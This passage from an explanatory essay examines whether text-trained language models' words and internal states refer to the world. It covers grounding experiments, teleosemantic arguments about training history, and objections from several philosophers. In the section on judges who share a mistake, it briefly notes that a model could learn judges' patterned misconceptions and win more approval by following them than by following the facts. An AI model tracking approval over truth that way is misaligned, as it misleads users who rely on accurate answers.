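GPT-3 could have memorised colour codes from the web. To control for this, Patel and Pavlick also rotated each domain, so that every word had a new position but its relations to the other words stayed the same. In a further version they shuffled the words at random, which destroyed those relations. GPT-3 gave the right word for unseen concepts this often:

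| Domain | Original | Rotated | Shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial words such as "left" | 28% | 27% | 13% |
| Compass directions | 30% | 29% | 8% |
| Colours | 23% | 21% | 11% |

Shuffling made a large difference while rotation made almost none, which is good evidence that GPT-3 used the relations between the words rather than just memorising the answers. Its accuracy was still low. Guessing among the possible answers would give 16% for the spatial words and 13% for the compass directions. The scoring was also lenient, counting "red" as correct for "deep tuscan red". The GPT-2 models did no better than guessing on directions, so the ability may depend on scale.

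Harnad would point out that GPT-3 matched words only to numbers, not to anything it could see. The researchers also chose the domain and supplied the first word-number pairs, which is the help the illustration suggests a model would need.

### Smell, touch and movement

Colours and directions have a simple structure that people often describe in words. Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) covered far more of human experience in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*. They asked four models to rate about 4,442 words that people had already rated on 18 scales. Seven scales, such as how pleasant or exciting a word is, were not directly about the senses or movement. Six were about the senses, such as how much one experiences a flower by smelling it, and five were about actions with parts of the body, such as the hands or the mouth. GPT-3.5 and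 PaLM had learned from text alone, while GPT-4 and Gemini had also learned from images.

Xu and colleagues counted a model as matching people on a scale unless they found evidence that it agreed with individual people less than those people agreed with each other. The four models matched people in 16 of 28 comparisons on the scales unrelated to the senses or movement, 4 of 24 on the sensory scales and 2 of 20 on the movement scales. All six matches on the sensory and movement scales came from GPT-4, and none came from the text-only models.

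Learning from images may explain part of GPT-4's advantage over GPT-3.5, since that advantage was largest on the scales most closely related to vision. But GPT-4 was also newer and differed in other ways, and Gemini, which had also learned from images, had no matches on the sensory or movement scales. The test also measures only the numbers a model gives when asked, which may not reflect everything it represents. Ciaccio and Rinaldi (2025), in *Refining the multimodality of semantic representations*, welcome such comparisons as a way to separate what people learn through language from what they learn through their senses and actions.

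A later result makes it less likely that the poor ratings reflect a limit on what models can learn from text. *Contextualized sensorimotor norms* (August 2026) reports that Wu and colleagues found that models gave substantially better ratings after further training on some of the human ratings. This training gave the models no new senses, since the ratings are only words and numbers. Perhaps the models already had the relevant structure, and a few examples were enough to bring it out. The training might also have taught them how people use the rating scales, which would be less interesting.

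### Structure shared by words and images

In February 2026, Ramidi and Scharp proposed in *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* that shared structure could solve the symbol grounding problem. They hypothesize that systems trained separately on text, images, sound or brain recordings arrange their vectors in similar ways. Some of the studies they review are real versions of the matching illustration. In one, researchers gave a program about 21 matched pairs of words and images, and it had to match two new words to two new images using only their similarities to those pairs. It was right about 80% of the time, and about 90% with 83 pairs, compared with 50% by chance. In another, a program given no pairs had to sort pictures into ten categories by comparing the structure of an image model with that of a language model. It was right 51% of the time, compared with 10% by chance.

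These results support the claim that matching can rely largely on structure. But the researchers chose the ten categories on both sides, and they matched two sets of representations. Ramidi and Scharp themselves observe that the word "dragon" and pictures of dragons occupy similar places in their respective structures, although dragons don't exist. A word can therefore fit the shared structure without referring to anything.

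They also suggest how the octopus could find out what the islanders are talking about. Given a camera, it could build vectors for what it sees and try to align them with the vectors for the islanders' words. It might then work out what "coconut" refers to without having seen one. This may well be possible, but it requires visual input, which a text-only model lacks.

Ramidi and Scharp acknowledge that some of the similarity might come from the methods that produce the vectors, or from the way human brains process information. Their own explanation is causal. People often come across mountains and trails together, so they also write about them together. Ramidi and Scharp propose that words have their meanings because patterns in the world caused the patterns in the text. On this account, structure alone does not give words their meanings, and "mountain" is about mountains partly because mountains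 helped cause what people wrote. The proposal needs an account of which causes count, since many things besides mountains affect what people write about them.

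## The case that text-trained models refer to the world

*The Vector Grounding Problem* offers the account of causes that Ramidi and Scharp's proposal needs. Coelho Mollo and Millière posted it in 2023 and published a revised version in February 2026. They argue that a text-only model can have internal states about horses or uranium if its training selected those states because they carried information about such things.

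### Five kinds of grounding

Researchers use the word "grounding" for several different things, and Coelho Mollo and Millière distinguish five:

- *Referential grounding* connects a representation to the thing it is about, such as the word "Paris" to the city.
- *Sensorimotor grounding* connects a word to perceptions and actions, such as "football" to the sight of a pitch and the movement of kicking.
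- *Relational grounding* connects a word to other words, such as "bachelor" to "unmarried" and "male".
- *Communicative grounding* is what two speakers do to make sure they mean the same thing, for example by asking each other to rephrase something unclear.
- *Epistemic grounding* connects words to a store of information, as in MYCIN, a 1970s program that looked up patients' symptoms in a set of medical rules.

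They hold that only referential grounding answers Harnad's question. They object that conceptual role only links one representation to another, and all the other kinds of grounding face the same objection. They apply it to Harnad's own solution, arguing that linking "horse" to stored copies of how horses look helps only if those copies are themselves about horses. If the copies are about horses because they resemble them, then the resemblance provides the connection to the world, and we would need a theory of how it does so.

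Harnad replied to the preprint in a blog post, *Vector Grounding?* (2023). He repeated that grounding is a direct capacity to recognise and handle things, not just a link between two representations. According to Rhee's *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026), the published version also counts direct contact between the senses and the world as sensorimotor grounding, but denies that reference requires it. The disagreement is therefore about whether second-hand contact with horses can be enough.

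### Information and selection

Coelho Mollo and Millière take two conditions for referential grounding from philosophical work on how brain states can be about things. The first is that the state carries information about the thing. Smoke carries information about fire because fire causes it, and certain neurons in the visual cortex carry information about edges because edges in view activate them. This condition is easy to meet, since every effect carries information about its cause. The second is that the system uses the state because of the information it carries, as an animal uses information about edges to find food.

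The other condition is that selection gave the state the function of carrying this information. A heart pumps blood and makes a noise, but its function is to pump, because pumping helped past animals with hearts to survive. Learning can also select, by strengthening whatever leads to success. Philosophers call theories that explain meaning through such functions *teleosemantics*.

The selection condition makes error possible. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, give the example of a state in a frog's brain that is usually caused by flies but sometimes by bees. If the state meant whatever causes it, it would mean "fly or bee" and could never be wrong. But if the state exists because it helped the frog's ancestors catch flies, its function is to indicate flies, and it misrepresents a bee as a fly when a bee causes it. A theory of meaning has to allow for error,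 since a sentence like "there is a horse in the field" can be false.

### Text as a link to the world

Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that text carries an "imprint" of the world because its writers were dealing with the world. Even the order of words can reflect the order of events, as in Caesar's "Veni, vidi, vici". The text therefore gives the model's states an indirect causal connection to the things people wrote about.

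People rely on such connections too. Most of us know of enriched uranium only through what others have said or written, yet our thoughts still refer to it. Coelho Mollo and Millière think a language model is connected to uranium through other people in the same way. Its states came to be about uranium through those people, but they don't need a reader to interpret them now, and Harnad's problem concerned only dependence on an interpreter.

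In a 2026 blog post, Coelho Mollo and Millière acknowledge a limit to this comparison. A text-only model has learned about the world only through other people, whereas someone who reads about uranium has seen and handled other metals. Harnad would say that the reading is meaningful because of this earlier experience. Coelho Mollo and Millière's argument depends heavily on the selection condition here, because an indirect causal connection is easy to come by.

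### Training on human judgments

Predicting the next token looks like a task about language alone, since success depends only on which token comes next in the text. Coelho Mollo and Millière call predicting the next token the model's proximate function, and ask whether training also gives the model an ultimate function that depends on what the world is like. They argue mainly that post-training does, because developers often ask the people who judge the model's answers to reward factual accuracy.

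Suppose the model is asked for the capital of Australia and answers sometimes "Canberra" and sometimes "Sydney". Judges asked to choose the more accurate answer prefer "Canberra", and training strengthens the internal states that led to it. A single question might teach the model only to produce one word. But over many questions, such as where Australia's parliament meets or where its ministers work, training would favour a state that carries information about which city is the capital. On this theory, the state then has the function of carrying that information, so if the model later answers "Sydney", it has misrepresented the capital.

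A model that often invents facts can still have states about the world, because something can have a function and often fail to perform it. The argument applies most clearly to subjects where the judges were asked to reward accuracy.

### When the judges share a mistake

Now suppose all the judges believe the capital is Sydney. They prefer the false answer, so training strengthens the states that lead to "Sydney". Even when the judges are right, training favours the answer they believe, and the fact affects training only by influencing what they believe. The state's function therefore seems to be to track the judges' beliefs, and if so, "Sydney" is not an error.

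A defender could reply that the judges' opinions are mostly true, so over thousands of questions, states that carry information about the facts do well *because* they carry it. On this view, the answer about Sydney is an isolated error that the model has been taught. This is plausible if the judges' mistakes are scattered. But if the mistakes follow a pattern, such as a shared misconception about medicine, a model could learn the pattern and get more approval by following it than by following the facts.

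Coelho Mollo and Millière regard general worries about exactly what a state represents as misguided, because they think of theories of content as scientific explanations of what systems do. But these two accounts of the state predict different answers whenever the judges are wrong, so evidence could in principle decide between them, though it is hard to find. Millière and Buckner report that Levinstein and Herrmann (2024) tested *probes*, which are simple classifiers trained to read some feature from a model's internal activity. Probes trained to tell true statements from false ones did worse than chance on the negations of the same statements. They had apparently learned a feature that merely correlates with truth, such as being a simple positive sentence of the kind found on Wikipedia. This shows how easily researchers can mistake something else for a state that tracks facts, though it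 doesn't show that models lack such states.

If a state tracks the judges' opinions, it is still about something outside the text, since people's beliefs are part of the world. But anyone who wants the model's answer to be about Australia needs the state to track Australia itself rather than the judges' opinions.

Training on automatically checked results, which became common in 2025, avoids part of this difficulty. Coelho Mollo and Millière do not discuss it in the 2025 version of their paper or in their 2026 post, but their argument extends to it. If training rewards a model only when its program passes tests, the reward depends on what the program does when it runs, not on anyone's opinion of it. However, many checkers only compare an answer with a stored one, which may be wrong. For most questions about horses or capitals, the best a checker can do is compare the answer with something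 a person has written.

### What prediction alone might teach

Coelho Mollo and Millière also argue, more tentatively, that pre-training alone can sometimes select states that are about the world. Because each situation can be described in many ways, a model can predict text more efficiently by representing the situation than by memorising the descriptions, and training favours the more efficient solution.

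Their main example is Othello-GPT, which Li and colleagues introduced in 2023. In Othello, two players place discs on a board and turn over any opposing discs they trap between their own. The researchers trained a model to predict the next move from lists of earlier moves, without giving it the rules or showing it a board. They found that its internal states encoded the position on the board. Nanda and colleagues (2023) then showed that simple linear probes could read from these states whether each square was "mine", "yours" or "empty" from the perspective of the player about to move. When they changed the state for a square from "yours" to "mine", the model's predictions changed to fit the altered board, which is good evidence that the model uses this information.

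Coelho Mollo and Millière do not think this carries over to language in general. Othello has a fixed set of pieces and exact rules, and ordinary text is much messier, so they expect pre-training to produce such states only in limited domains. Millière and Buckner add that later studies found Othello-GPT works out the board using a "bag of heuristics", many local and sometimes conflicting rules, rather than one consistent method.

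Another difference between Othello and ordinary subjects matters more for reference: the moves completely determine the position, so anyone who knows the rules can work out the board from the list of moves. No text determines in this way whether there is a horse in a particular field. One could therefore say that the Othello model's states only summarise the text it has read. The experiments show that predicting text can produce an internal model of what the text describes, but they leave open whether that model's states refer to anything outside the text.

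Some researchers think that when a user gives a model a few examples of a task, as Patel and Pavlick did with colour words and their codes, the model works out a temporary goal from the examples and adjusts its internal activity to meet it. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that if the task concerns the world, the temporary goal might too. Their argument depends on a disputed account of how models learn from examples, so it adds little to the argument from post-training.

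### Objections to the appeal to training history

In *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, a response to the 2023 preprint, Grindrod (2024) finds it odd that a "relatively marginal procedure" like fine-tuning could decide whether a model's states have meaning. Most of a model's abilities come from pre-training, and GPT-3 produced impressive text before anyone trained it on human preferences. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that impressive output doesn't settle whether a system's states have meaning. Many simple animals have states that are about things, and a complex system could produce impressive output without having any such states. This reply is fair, but it implies that two models could produce the same sentence about uranium while only one of them referred to uranium. Grindrod's objection has lost some force since 2024 because post-training now contributes much more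 to what models can do.

Grindrod argues against pre-training with the example of a model trained on a sophisticated artificial language in which no expression refers to anything. This model could learn to predict the next token as well as one trained on ordinary text, so success at prediction does not show that a model's states are about the world. That is correct, but the model in the example would not meet the information condition, because nothing in the world shaped its text. The example leaves open whether a model's states are about the world when its text comes from people describing the world.

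Another objection is that meaning should not depend on history at all. Coelho Mollo and Millière imagine an untrained model whose random starting parameters happen to match those of a fully trained model. They accept that the untrained model's states would not be about anything, even though the two models would behave identically. Without a history of selection, they say, nothing makes some of its outputs correct and others incorrect. Even brief further training would start to change that. An ordinary copy of a trained model differs because its parameters come from the original's training.

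They also consider a model that has had only pre-training but happens to end up with the same parameters as a model that has also had post-training. It would have only the reference that pre-training can provide. These verdicts follow from the theory, and philosophers who hold it say the same about a human duplicate created by a lightning strike. The theory also implies that no test of what a model can do would reveal whether it refers. Anyone who wants meaning to help explain a model's answers will find that uncomfortable, because the pre-trained duplicate gives the same answers without it.

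Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’?*, accepts that training selects a model's states but argues that it selects them for producing text that satisfies human judges. The judges compare the text with their own beliefs, and the model receives only a score. A frog's success depends directly on the world, because a frog that snaps at shadows goes hungry. Cojocariu concludes that the model is connected to the world only through the judges and that teleosemantics, which philosophers developed for animals such as frogs, does not apply to it.

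Cojocariu illustrates this with settlers who take a model trained on Earth to Mars. The settlers soon use "outside" differently, because going outside without protection would kill them. The model keeps recommending a walk outside for fresh air until someone trains it on text from Mars. Cojocariu concludes that the model's states follow text about a world and not the world itself. But a person who had read only about Earth might give the same bad advice. We would say this person was wrong about conditions outside, and the advice can only be wrong if it is about something.

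The point about judges is harder to answer. A pupil who learns capitals from a teacher's marks also gets no feedback except approval, yet has beliefs about capitals, but the pupil already knows what cities are from living in one. Coelho Mollo and Millière think that selection through learning can create reference without such prior experience, while Cojocariu holds, much as Harnad does, that encounters with things must come before words. The case of the shared mistake somewhat favours Cojocariu, because the frog's states have to fit the flies whatever anyone believes about them.

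### Reference through a language community

Other philosophers think that a model's words can refer whether or not its internal states have the right functions. Mandelkern and Linzen (2024) start from the philosopher Saul Kripke's theory that a name refers through a chain of speakers, as in Pavlick's example of her grandmother, which begins when someone gives the name to a person or thing. You can refer to the mathematician Peano even if you know almost nothing about him and half of what you believe about him is false. Rhee takes Mandelkern and Linzen's point to be that models learn from words with "natural histories" of use, not from bare strings of letters. If a model counts as part of the language community, its words can refer to what the community's words refer to.

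This approach easily handles the case of the judges who think Sydney is the capital. "Sydney" in the model's answer refers to Sydney because it does so in English, so the answer is false. The approach also gives post-training no special role. But it explains less about the model, since it leaves open whether anything inside the model represents Sydney. Grindrod prefers a related approach for this reason, and argues that a model's output can be meaningful because it draws on an existing language, even if its internal states are not about anything.

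Much of this case depends on what it takes to belong to a language community. Kripke said that a speaker who picks up a name must intend to use it for the same thing as the person they got it from, and it is unclear whether models have intentions. Millière and Buckner describe two responses to this problem. Koch (2025) argues that a model's design takes the place of the intention, since developers build models to continue existing patterns of use. Pepp (2025) argues that no intention is needed, because people can pass on a name by mechanically repeating it.

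New names are harder to explain. Lederman and Mahowald (2024) observe that a model can draw a picture with typed characters and then name its parts. No chain of earlier speakers leads to those parts, so the names cannot have inherited their reference. Lederman and Mahowald suggest that we may credit a model with intentions if that best explains its behaviour. This makes the theory more demanding than it first seemed, at least for new names.

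### Images, robots and agents

On Coelho Mollo and Millière's theory, a model can refer without images or a body, and adding them does not guarantee that it will. OpenAI's 2021 model CLIP learned to match images with their captions. Coelho Mollo and Millière doubt that its states refer, because training selected them only for matching and not for tracking anything beyond that. They seem to treat CLIP less generously than Othello-GPT. A caption that mentions a dog usually goes with a picture of a dog, so tracking dogs is an efficient way to match the two, just as tracking the board is an efficient way to predict moves.

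SayCan, a 2022 system, uses a language model to break an instruction into steps that a robot can carry out. The developers did not train the language model further on whether the robot succeeded, so the model's states have the same functions as before, and the robot's body adds nothing to what they refer to. RT-2, by contrast, was trained to turn images and instructions directly into robot movements. This training favoured states that carry information useful for handling objects, which gives those states a new connection to the world.

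In their 2026 post, Coelho Mollo and Millière say that the most interesting systems are now those like RT-2, such as Google's Gemini Robotics, whose training links perception and action to success. This kind of training also helps with the problem of shared mistakes. If a robot's internal state misrepresents where a cup is, the robot will fail to pick it up even if every human judge makes the same mistake.

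They raise a new difficulty about agents, which combine one or more language models with tools, external memory and the ability to run code. It is not obvious whether the states that are about the world belong to the language model, a planning component, or the whole system as it works through a task. Different parts may also refer to things for different reasons, because they have different histories.

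They also suggest that a model's states may be about things for which people have no concept. Training rewards a model for tracking whatever helps it predict text or win approval, and what it tracks need not match human categories. The state that produces "Canberra" might track something that no human word describes, a mixture of the capital of Australia and what the judges believe.
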